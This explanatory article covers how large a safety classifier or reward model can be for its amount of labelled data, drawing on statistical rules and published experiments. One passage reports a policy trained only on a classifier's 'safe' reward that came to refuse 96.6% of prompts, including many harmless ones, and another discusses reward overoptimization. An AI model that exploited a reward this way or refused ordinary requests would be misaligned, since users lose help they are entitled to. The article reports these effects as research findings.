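# How many parameters a safety classifier or reward model can reliably fit given its training data

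## What it means to fit parameters reliably

A safety classifier labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. AI companies run safety classifiers alongside chatbots to stop dangerous exchanges. A reward model scores responses, and developers train it to give higher scores to the ones people prefer. Companies use those scores to train chatbots to give good answers. Both kinds of model usually begin as a language model with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights). Developers then tune that network on labelled examples, and may have ten thousand or a few million of them.

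The useful measure of how large a safety classifier or reward model can be is its supportable size, the largest size at which adding parameters still lowers the error on new data by more than the measurement noise. This size depends on the pretrained network, the labels and the task, so developers have to measure it and can't calculate it from a fixed ratio of parameters to examples. Older statistical rules keep the number of parameters well below the number of examples, but they assume that the model learns everything from those examples, and a pretrained network has already learned most of what it needs.

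Published safety classifiers follow no common ratio of parameters to training examples either. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, lists the sizes and training sets of the models it evaluates. The table below shows seven of them, with parameters per example calculated from those figures. F1 combines the share of flagged text that is harmful with the share of harmful text that the model flags.

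| Model | Parameters | Training examples | Parameters per example | F1 on prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-1 | 7 billion | 13,997 | 500,000 | 39.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 10,500 | 190,000 | 49.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 10,500 | 860,000 | 60.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86,759 | 81,000 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 1.19 million | 6,700 | 88.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 2.80 million | 210 | 88.2 |
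| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 2.80 million | 2,900 | 88.3 |

The two ShieldGemma models were trained on the same number of examples, and the larger one scores eleven points higher despite having more than four times as many parameters per example. The two YuFeng-XGuard models score the same. Across the table, models with fewer parameters per example tend to score higher, but the models also differ in base network, labelling and year. Wu and colleagues call their own comparison of training-data scale suggestive rather than causal.

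### How developers build the two models

Building a safety classifier starts with a pretrained network, which has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The network turns any input into lists of numbers called activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and takes 4,096 numbers from its final layer for each prompt. A small classifier takes these numbers as input. The simplest version is a new output layer that multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds one constant, so it has 4,097 trainable parameters. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the sum z into a probability p that the prompt is harmful.

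Training adjusts weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the labels. For a classifier the usual choice is cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a harmful example and y = 0 for a harmless one, the loss on that example is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Some classifiers write the label as text instead of adding a layer to predict it. One variant described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does this, while the other attaches new classification layers to the last hidden state and trains them with cross-entropy, which penalizes a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one.

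A reward model has nearly the same anatomy. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, developers commonly attach a small linear layer to a language model's final hidden state so that it produces a single score, r. The labels are different, though. People find it hard to give a response an absolute mark, so annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one; that makes one comparison. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, connects those choices to scores:

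P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 82% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction and losses, because the formula uses only the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In that respect, a reward model and a safety classifier solve the same kind of statistical problem.

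### Overfitting and the generalization gap

Developers divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as the model's size and when to stop training, and hold back the test set until the end to estimate the error on new examples. *Safety Beyond the Interface* uses an 80/10/10 split, which leaves about 209,000 of the 261,000 prompts in one of its datasets for training. Lambert notes that most developers train reward models for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data, to avoid overfitting.

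A model underfits when it misses structure in the data, so its error is high on both training data and new data. It overfits when it learns accidental features of the training sample, such as a mislabelled prompt or a phrase that happened to occur only in harmful examples. As it overfits, its error on the training data keeps falling while its error on new data rises. The extreme case is a model flexible enough to memorise every label.

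The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of its training prompts and 8% of new ones has a gap of seven percentage points. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) uses a relative version that divides the gap by the error on new data, which here gives 7/8, or 0.875. A large gap is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a model is worse than one with a smaller gap. A model with 0% training error and 5% error on new data has a larger gap than one with 8% and 8.5%, but it is still the better model on the data at hand.

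### Total, trainable and effective parameters

Arguments about model size often go wrong because "parameters" can refer to three different counts. A developer with 10,000 labelled prompts could train every weight in the 8-billion-parameter network. The developer could instead freeze the network and train an adapter, a small set of added weights; low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a well-known example. The third option, which takes the least compute, is to train only the 4,097-weight output layer and freeze everything else.

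The total parameter count, including frozen weights, is about 8 billion in every case. Trainable parameters are the weights that the labelled data may change, and their number varies widely. Full tuning has 8 billion of them, or 800,000 per prompt. Earlier work that Aghajanyan and colleagues cite tuned models effectively with a couple of percent of their weights; 2% would be 160 million, or 16,000 per prompt. Training only the output layer gives 0.4 per prompt. The same network and data can therefore satisfy an old counting rule or break it by a factor of many thousands, depending on which weights the developer unfreezes.

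Effective parameters are the number of independent directions in which the labelled data actually determine the model. Nobody can read this number off the architecture, but Li and colleagues proposed a way in 2018 to estimate something close to it, and Aghajanyan and colleagues applied that method to pretrained language models. They kept the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of d numbers, which a fixed random projection P spread across all the weights of the network:

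θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d).

They repeated this with d between 10 and 10,000 and looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the accuracy of full tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, a d of about 200 was enough on a paraphrase task with roughly 3,700 training examples. A similar task with 363,000 examples, about a hundred times as many, needed a d of 774, less than four times as large. BERT-Base, a smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two tasks. Across more than a dozen pretrained models, the larger ones tended to need a smaller d, the opposite of what one would expect from simply counting weights.

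The 90% threshold is loose. If full tuning reaches 85% accuracy, a solution at 76.5% counts as satisfactory, and that 8.5-point difference may decide whether a safety classifier is usable. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that pretrained networks need few new directions to learn most of a task, but it doesn't show that tuning 200 parameters would produce an acceptable classifier.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) computes a model's effective dimensionality from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of weight space. The data pin down the weights in directions with strong curvature. Among models that already fit their training data well, effective dimensionality tracks test loss much better than the raw parameter count does, and wider networks can have a lower effective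 dimensionality despite their extra weights. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) adds that effective dimension depends on both the model and the data and is usually orders of magnitude below the parameter count, so changing the labels may change it even if the network stays the same.

### Three tests of a reliable fit

A fit is reliable if its error on new data meets a stated target and stays stable across training runs and data samples, and if these results hold in the conditions where the model is used. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

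Developers have to set the error target before training and specify which data it applies to, because the best model size can change with the measure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a family of reward models built on one series of base networks. Their average score over seven benchmarks rises steadily with size, from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. But on JudgeBench, one of the seven, the model with 1.7 billion parameters scores 72.9, compared with 69.5 at 4 billion and 73.4 at 8 billion. A developer who cared only about JudgeBench would have little reason to use either of the larger models.

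Stability matters because training on the same examples in a different order produces a different classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect requests about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts for exactly one epoch and averaging scores over three data orderings. When they retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of a large model, they found no clear trend, and any gain from more layers was within the noise between runs. A developer who ran each setting only once would still have seen a "best" number of layers, but it would have been best by chance. Redrawing the training sample tests how much the result also depends on which examples the developer happened to collect.

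Validity in use is the hardest of these to establish, since ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers trained on language models' internal activations and found that they mostly learned surface patterns such as instruction formats and trigger words. Simple counts of short word sequences did about as well, and the classifiers failed badly on datasets from which the researchers had removed the harmful meaning but not the surface patterns. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) had better results. Its linear probes (linear classifiers on a frozen network's activations) kept similar ranking quality when moved from a base model to its successors. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of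 harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A probe with only a few thousand trainable weights can look safe by any rule based on parameter count and still be unreliable in use.

Held-out data can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Cunningham and colleagues' partly retrained classifiers had a much higher validation loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the test set, which included kinds of attack absent from training. Choosing by validation loss alone would have rejected good classifiers.

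### What each model has to get right

A safety classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless text it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful text it lets through. Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, a classifier needs a high detection rate at a very low false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this kind raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, which the company considered worth reducing. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic.

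A classifier can have a high F1 score and still block too many harmless prompts. In the evaluation by Wu and colleagues, PolyGuard-8B has the best F1 for prompts, 91.2%, and a false-positive rate of 9.1%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for Anthropic's classifiers, because the benchmark covers far more kinds of harm than they do, but blocking one harmless prompt in eleven would make most products unusable.

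Confirming a low false-positive rate also requires a large test set. If a classifier flags none of n harmless prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true false-positive rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false positives. Cunningham and colleagues found the detection rate at any single false-positive rate too noisy to use, so they averaged it over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

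A reward model has to rank responses correctly and needs no threshold. The basic measure is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score, with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on these comparisons isn't enough, because developers use the scores to train a policy, the language model that writes the responses. Training moves the policy towards responses that score well, including some unlike any in the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the data don't fully determine the reward for such responses. Training the policy too far towards them is called overoptimization.

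A good safety classifier can still make a poor reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the classifier's "safe" verdict as its only reward. A separate classifier then rated 100% of the policy's responses as safe, but the policy's refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so many refusals were proper, but if the rate covers the whole set, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. The classifier may have labelled every response correctly, since a refusal is usually safe. More parameters in the classifier would not have fixed the problem, because the reward did not include helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing brought the refusal rate down to 5.3%, with 98.1% of responses still rated safe.

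To size a model, a developer starts with a rough count of parameters and examples, then chooses which weights to train and plots learning curves, which show how error falls as data grow. The developer then corrects the estimate for data quality and compares it with published experiments on reward models and safety classifiers. The last step, before anyone relies on the model, is to check for kinds of overfitting that held-out accuracy doesn't reveal.

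## A first estimate from counting parameters and examples

Before training, a developer knows how many weights each design would train and how many labelled examples there are. Statisticians have several rules for judging from these two numbers whether a model is too large. The rules are sensible for a small output layer on a frozen network. For full tuning of a network with billions of weights, they require more labelled examples than anyone has, but such networks often work well.

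### The one-in-ten rule

The best-known rule comes from medical statistics, where researchers fit equations that predict a patient's risk of an outcome, such as relapse, from things like age and blood pressure. The rule requires ten events, meaning patients who had the outcome, for each parameter in the equation. If 40 of the 300 patients in a study relapse, the equation can have four parameters. When most patients have the outcome, researchers count those who didn't, because the size of the smaller group limits how much they can learn from the data.

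Harmful text is often the smaller class in a safety classifier's training set. The output layer described earlier has 4,097 trainable parameters, so the rule requires about 41,000 harmful prompts and at least as many harmless ones. If a tenth of the prompts are harmful, the whole training set must contain about 410,000. Fully tuning an 8-billion-parameter network would require 80 billion examples of the smaller class. The largest training set in the earlier table of published classifiers has 2.8 million examples, counting both classes.

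The estimate is similar for a reward model's linear output layer. The layer has 4,096 parameters that affect the comparison, because the constant cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other. A developer can list the two responses in either order, so neither answer is rarer than the other, and the rule requires about 82,000 comparisons.

There is little evidence for the number ten. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, trace it mainly to simulation studies from the 1990s. Those studies focused more on how well a regression estimates the effect of each factor than on how well the finished equation predicts. Other statisticians have proposed fewer than ten events per parameter, or 15, 20 or 50. Riley and colleagues also note that the rule applies to every parameter a researcher considers, including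 those dropped from the final equation.

### A formula in place of the rule

Riley and colleagues replace the rule with four sample size calculations and use the largest result. The first finds how many examples are needed to estimate the overall share of positive cases to within five percentage points, which is 385 when that share is one half. The second finds how many are needed to limit the average error in the predicted probabilities. With 10 parameters and an outcome that occurs in 30% of people, keeping that error to 0.05 requires 461 people.

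The third calculation deals with overfitting, which makes an equation's predictions too extreme. It might assign a probability of 0.98 to cases whose true probability is 0.90. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking predictions towards the average, and Riley and colleagues look for a sample large enough that the necessary shrinkage is at most 10%. The formula is

n = P / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)],

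where P is the number of parameters, S is 0.9 for a shrinkage of 10%, and R² is the Cox-Snell R-squared, a measure of how much of the outcome the inputs explain. With 20 parameters and an R² of 0.1, n is 1,698. If 30% of those people have the outcome, the equation has 25.5 events per parameter, far more than ten. The fourth calculation limits the difference between the model's apparent fit on its training data and its fit on new data.

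The developer has to guess R² in advance, and the number of prompts needed depends heavily on the guess. For the probe on 4,096 activations, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the highest possible R² is 0.75. If the activations explain little about the labels and R² is 0.1, the third calculation gives about 348,000 prompts, or 42 examples of each class per parameter. If R² is 0.5, the third calculation gives about 51,000 prompts and the fourth raises that to about 76,000, or 9 examples of each class per parameter. The old rule is therefore about right for a probe on activations that already separate the classes well, but much too lenient when the activations are only weakly related to the labels.

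The formula assumes ordinary logistic regression, with no penalty on large weights. That method fails when some setting of the weights perfectly separates the two classes of training examples, because the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. A probe with thousands of inputs can easily separate its training examples this way. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* studies the problem in simulated models with ten predictors. A developer with a very accurate probe should treat the formula's answer as a minimum.

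### VC dimension and the Baum-Haussler bound

Medical equations are linear and neural networks aren't, so theorists needed a more general measure of a model's flexibility. The usual one is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points on a page into any two groups, as long as the points don't lie in a row. No line can produce every grouping of four points, so the VC dimension of a line in the plane is three. A linear classifier with k inputs has a VC dimension of k + 1. The output layer has 4,096 inputs, so its VC dimension is 4,097, the same as its number of parameters.

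A model that can produce every labelling of its training set will fit the labels even if they are unrelated to the inputs, so a low training error is no evidence of learning. When the examples greatly outnumber the VC dimension, the model can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. If it still matches nearly all the labels, it has very probably found a real pattern.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, turned this idea into a sample size for networks of threshold units, which output only +1 or −1. For a network with W weights and N units, they showed that the VC dimension is at most about 2W log₂(2.718N). They then proved that a network almost certainly makes errors on no more than a fraction ε of new examples if it gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its m training examples right and

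m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε).

They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any training method that uses fewer examples than some constant times W/ε will fail on some kinds of data. Dropping the constants and the logarithm leaves a rule of thumb, m ≈ W/ε. At an error of 10%, that means ten examples per weight, which the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested from experience.

For a target error of 10%, this rule requires about ten examples per parameter. The medical rule uses the same number but counts only examples in the rarer class, whereas this rule counts all examples and requires more of them as the target error falls. The 4,097-parameter output layer needs about 41,000 examples for an error of 10%, 410,000 for 1% and 4.1 million for 0.1%. An 8-billion-parameter network needs 80 billion for an error of 10%.

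The rule of thumb requires far fewer examples than the theorem. A small network with ten hidden units on top of the 4,096 activations has 40,981 weights and 11 units, counting the output. At 10% error, the rule of thumb gives about 410,000 examples for this network, and the theorem gives 107 million. Baum and Haussler considered the 32 in their formula an overestimate and expected the true constants to be closer to 1.

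Both results cover the worst case. The guarantee has to hold for any distribution of data and any way of choosing the weights, while real text is far more regular than the worst case. It also assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the training set, which is seldom true of a safety classifier whose users keep inventing new attacks. The paper also anticipates later work by showing that if training sets most of a network's weights to zero, the bound depends mainly on the number of weights that remain and only logarithmically on the total number.

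### Networks that fit random labels

By the 2010s, image classifiers had many more weights than training examples and still did well on new images. One possible explanation was that they were less flexible than their size suggested. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) tested this by replacing the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The networks had between 24 and 35 weights per training image. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common measures against overfitting.

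| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

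All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but learned nothing that helped with new images. The same networks, trained the same way on true labels, did much better than chance on new images. Inception and the three-layer plain network have about the same number of weights, and both memorized every random label, but after training on true labels their accuracies on new images differed by 33 percentage points, so neither the number of weights nor the ability to memorize predicts how well a network will generalize.

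The experiment shows that the VC argument gives no useful bound for such networks. If a network can match any labelling of the training set, a bound based on its flexibility allows an error of up to 100% on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the bound is no more useful when applied only to the functions that training reaches in practice. If those were a small, simple part of what the network can represent, the networks would have had a high training error on random labels, and they didn't.

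Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of false labels. They learned the real pattern in the images while memorizing the exceptions. Similarly, a safety classifier that scores perfectly on training data with some mislabelled prompts may have learned something useful and still have memorized every annotation mistake.

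These networks made many passes through the data and began to fit the random labels only after several passes. Reward models usually train for a single pass, which leaves much less opportunity to memorize. The experiment shows what a large network can memorize with enough training, but how much a given classifier has memorized depends on how its developer trained it.

### Double descent

Textbooks describe a U-shaped curve in which error on new data falls as a model gets larger, then rises once the model begins to overfit. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that error often falls again as the model gets larger still. In one experiment, they trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after giving 15% of the images a wrong label. As the networks became wider, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again. The peak came at the interpolation threshold,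 the size at which a network can only just fit all its training data.

The proposed explanation is that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training data, so forcing it to match even a few wrong labels distorts everything else it has learned. A much larger network can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels while preserving the general pattern. This also explains why label noise raises the peak and moves it towards larger models. With clean labels, CIFAR-10 produced only a plateau, though a harder dataset with 100 categories produced a peak without added noise.

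Linear regression has the same peak, in a form simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a developer fits d weights to n examples by least squares, that the true relation is linear, and that the labels contain random noise with variance σ². For normally distributed inputs, and n greater than d + 1, a standard result gives the average extra error on new data as

σ² × d / (n − d − 1).

With 4,096 weights and 4,200 examples, the extra error is about 40 times the noise variance. At 8,200 examples it equals the noise variance, and at 41,000 it is a ninth of it. Ten examples per weight is a reasonable standard for a linear model without regularization, and one example per weight is close to the worst choice. With fewer examples than weights, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest weights can have a lower error than a fit with about as many examples as weights, where error peaks. *More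 Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this case with the number of weights fixed. If a developer adds labels to such a probe and its error rises, the number of examples may have moved closer to that peak.

More data can also hurt larger models. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs, and models of some sizes did worse with the larger set. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so the extra data moved the peak in test error to those sizes.

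The position of the peak depends on the training procedure as well as the number of weights. Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. Longer training increases it, and data augmentation lowers it. A network with 8 billion weights trained for one pass through 50,000 prompts may not reach nearly zero training error, so its effective complexity could be below 50,000. Training the same network for ten passes could raise it above 50,000.

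It is less certain how much double descent matters for safety classifiers. Many of the image networks were trained for 4,000 epochs, far longer than anyone tunes a classifier. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because common practices such as early stopping suppress it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that the effect isn't specific to neural networks and that researchers had described it about three decades earlier. A developer is most likely to encounter it in an unregularized probe with roughly as many input features as examples. For a large tuned network, the main lesson is that a bad result at one intermediate size doesn't prove that every larger size will be worse.

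### Regularization and intrinsic dimension

If the raw count is a poor guide, something else must keep large models from overfitting. Regularization is one candidate. The term covers any measure that steers training towards simpler fits, such as weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. For a linear model with weight decay, statisticians can calculate an effective number of parameters:

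effective parameters = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

Here α is the strength of the penalty, and λᵢ measures how strongly the data constrain the weights in direction i. A direction counts as almost a full parameter when its λ is far above α, and as almost nothing when its λ is far below α. Suppose that, of the 4,096 directions in a probe, 100 have λ = 100α and the rest have λ = α/100. The sum is 99 + 40, or about 139. The one-in-ten rule would then require about 1,400 examples of the rarer class instead of 41,000. However, the penalty also suppresses any real signal in the directions with small λ, and a rare kind of harmful request may show up only in those directions.

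Regularization of this kind explains less about generalization in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network already generalized well without them. A larger version of Inception fit random ImageNet labels with about 90% accuracy even with its regularizers on. The researchers concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. They suggest that good generalization comes partly from the training algorithm. In linear models, gradient descent finds a fit with small weights even without explicit regularization.

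Intrinsic dimension gives an estimate made for pretrained networks. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured it as the number of directions they had to tune to reach 90% of full accuracy, and found that about 200 were enough for one task on RoBERTa-Large. They also trained a RoBERTa-Base network from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling as pretraining went on, although the network never saw the data for those tasks. Harder tasks needed more directions throughout. The decline during pretraining helps explain why the counting rules are so inaccurate for pretrained networks.

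The same researchers derived a bound in which the number of tuned directions, d, takes the place of the number of weights. With m training examples,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + O(√(d/m)),

where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. For RoBERTa-Large, √(d/m) is 0.24 on the paraphrase task with 3,700 examples and 0.046 on the similar task with 363,000. Using the network's full count of about 355 million weights for the smaller task would give 310, which says nothing about an error that can't exceed 1. Because of the missing constant, 0.24 doesn't mean 24 percentage points, but the comparison does show how much difference the choice of count makes.

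The bound applies only to a model trained within those d directions. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected ordinary tuning to behave similarly but did not prove it. The measurement also requires labelled data and many training runs, so it can't serve as a first estimate. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained 100 restricted versions, each with four learning rates. At the planning stage, the result is mostly useful as a reason to keep considering a large network that the raw count would rule out.

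### Memorization capacity

A model can memorize its labels only if it has enough capacity to store them. To measure this capacity, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence of 64 tokens contained 704 bits. Because no sequence helps to predict another, a trained model could predict a sequence better than chance only if it had stored information about it. As the number of sequences increased, the total information a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

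Adapters store somewhat less per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with LoRA adapters on frozen models and found between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Capacity depended on where they placed the adapter, since adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 2.0 bits per parameter on attention layers and 3.1 on MLP layers, which process each token separately.

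Classifiers store labels, and the capacity per parameter is lower for labels. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorize random labels. For a single linear layer, Morris and colleagues cite a classic limit of 2 bits per parameter.

A binary label contains at most one bit, so 50,000 labels contain at most 50,000 bits. If only 10% of the prompts are harmful, the labels are easier to guess and contain about 23,000 bits. The table compares the 50,000-bit figure with three models. The adapter is the smallest kind that Tan and colleagues attached to every linear layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Its range is from 0.8 bits per parameter to the 2.2 they measured on that model after 16,000 training steps. The range for full tuning is 0.8 to 3.6. Applying the figure for labels to adapters and to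 models of this size extrapolates beyond what was measured.

| What the developer trains | Trainable parameters | Capacity in bits | Capacity relative to 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 4,097 | about 8,200 | 0.16 times |
| Small adapter | 550,000 | 440,000 to 1.2 million | 9 to 24 times |
| All weights of an 8-billion-parameter network | 8 billion | 6 to 29 billion | 130,000 to 580,000 times |

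The output layer can't memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels, so high training accuracy on that many prompts shows it has found some regularity, though possibly only a surface one such as a trigger word. The small adapter could memorize every label several times over. At 0.8 bits per parameter, about 62,500 trainable parameters would be enough to memorize all 50,000 labels. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix already has 65,536.

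A model with spare capacity hasn't necessarily overfitted, though. These experiments measure what a model stores when there is nothing to learn except the individual examples and training continues for many thousands of steps. Real labels are mostly predictable from the text. Suppose a classifier's average loss on new prompts is 0.3 bits per label. Then a model can account for most of the 50,000 bits by learning the general pattern, leaving about 15,000 that it could memorize to lower its training loss further. Whether it memorizes them depends on the length of training, the learning rate and the regularization.

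Tan and colleagues demonstrated this dependence by training the same adapter on three-digit addition in two ways, by supervised learning from correct answers and by a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful attempts. At equal accuracy, the supervised version had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples, although both had the same capacity. When the researchers planted random two-digit secrets in the training records, the supervised adapter stored 92% of the secrets' content. Developers train safety classifiers and reward models by supervised learning, so these models may memorize details of their training examples too.

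A classifier with enough capacity to store all its training labels can still generalize, as the image networks of Zhang and colleagues did. Morris and colleagues found that their models, when trained on real text, memorized examples until they ran out of capacity and only then began to generalize. They suggest that a full model has to save space by sharing information between examples. If that held for classifiers, the best size would be slightly too small to store all the labels. But their models learned language from scratch, so the result may not carry over to pretrained classifiers. Enough capacity makes memorization possible, and a developer has to check the trained model to see whether it happened, as researchers have begun to do for reward models.

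### Using the estimate

Counting is most useful for probes and output layers, because their inputs are fixed and they have few parameters. Suppose a developer has 25,000 harmful and 25,000 harmless prompts. The one-in-ten rule allows 2,500 parameters, and a probe on 4,096 activations exceeds that by about 60%. For a shortfall of this size, the developer could reasonably label another 16,000 prompts of each class, combine the activations into 2,500 or fewer inputs, or keep all 4,096 and add weight decay.

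A simulation can replace the rule when more precision is worth some effort. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, describe a method that works with any kind of model, including penalized regression. For a probe, a developer could follow it in these steps:

1. Collect activations for a large number of unlabelled prompts that resemble real traffic.
2. Choose a reference probe, such as one from an earlier project, and treat its predicted probabilities as the truth.
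3. Use those probabilities to generate artificial labels for n of the prompts, and fit a new probe with the planned amount of weight decay.
4. Measure how much worse the new probe ranks the remaining prompts than the reference does, and repeat the process many times.
5. Increase n until the loss is acceptable in, say, 90% of the repetitions.

Probes take very little computation to fit, so a developer can repeat the simulation hundreds of times. Unlike the formulas for ordinary regression, the simulation also tests the developer's actual procedure, including the penalty. But it depends on the reference probe, and if the real task is harder than that probe implies, the simulation will underestimate the number of labels needed.

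For adapters and full tuning, counting can only suggest where to start. With the same 50,000 prompts, a developer might try a regularized probe, an adapter with about 50,000 trainable parameters, an adapter with about a million, and full tuning, each on base networks of around 0.6, 2 and 8 billion parameters. These sizes are widely spaced to find the right range first, and the developer can try intermediate sizes later. The counts don't predict which of these twelve candidates will perform better than the others. Full tuning of the largest network breaks the one-in-ten rule by a factor of more than three million and may still have the lowest error on new prompts. To compare the candidates, the developer has to choose the rank of each adapter and the other details of what to train, then train each candidate on increasing amounts of data and compare the fitted curves.

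## Choosing which parameters to train

After choosing a pretrained network, a developer can use the labelled data to train anything from one row of new weights to the whole network. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest option has about two million times as many trainable parameters as the smallest. The table calculates the counts from d, the number of activations at each layer (4,096); L, the number of layers (32); m, the inner width of the MLP in each layer (14,336); and k, the width of the keys and values in each layer's attention (1,024).

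| What the developer trains | Formula | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer, or a linear output layer | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| Linear probe on all layers | Ld + 1 | 131,073 |
| Output head with h = 512 hidden units | h(d + 2) + 1 | 2.1 million |
| LoRA adapter of rank r on every matrix in every layer | rL(9d + 2k + 3m) | 2.6 million at rank 1, 42 million at rank 16 |
| Last n layers | n(2d² + 2dk + 3dm) | 218 million for one layer, 3.5 billion for 16 |
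| All weights | total parameters | 8 billion |

A rank-16 adapter spread over the whole network has only about a fifth as many trainable weights as a single retrained layer.

### Linear probes and output layers

A linear output layer takes the network's final activations as input, while a developer can attach a linear probe to any layer. The rest of the network stays frozen, so the developer can save the activations once and refit the weights with little compute. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model of this kind with 2,049 trainable parameters, on a network with 2,048 activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the usual argument for training only these weights, that they alone depend entirely on the preference data.

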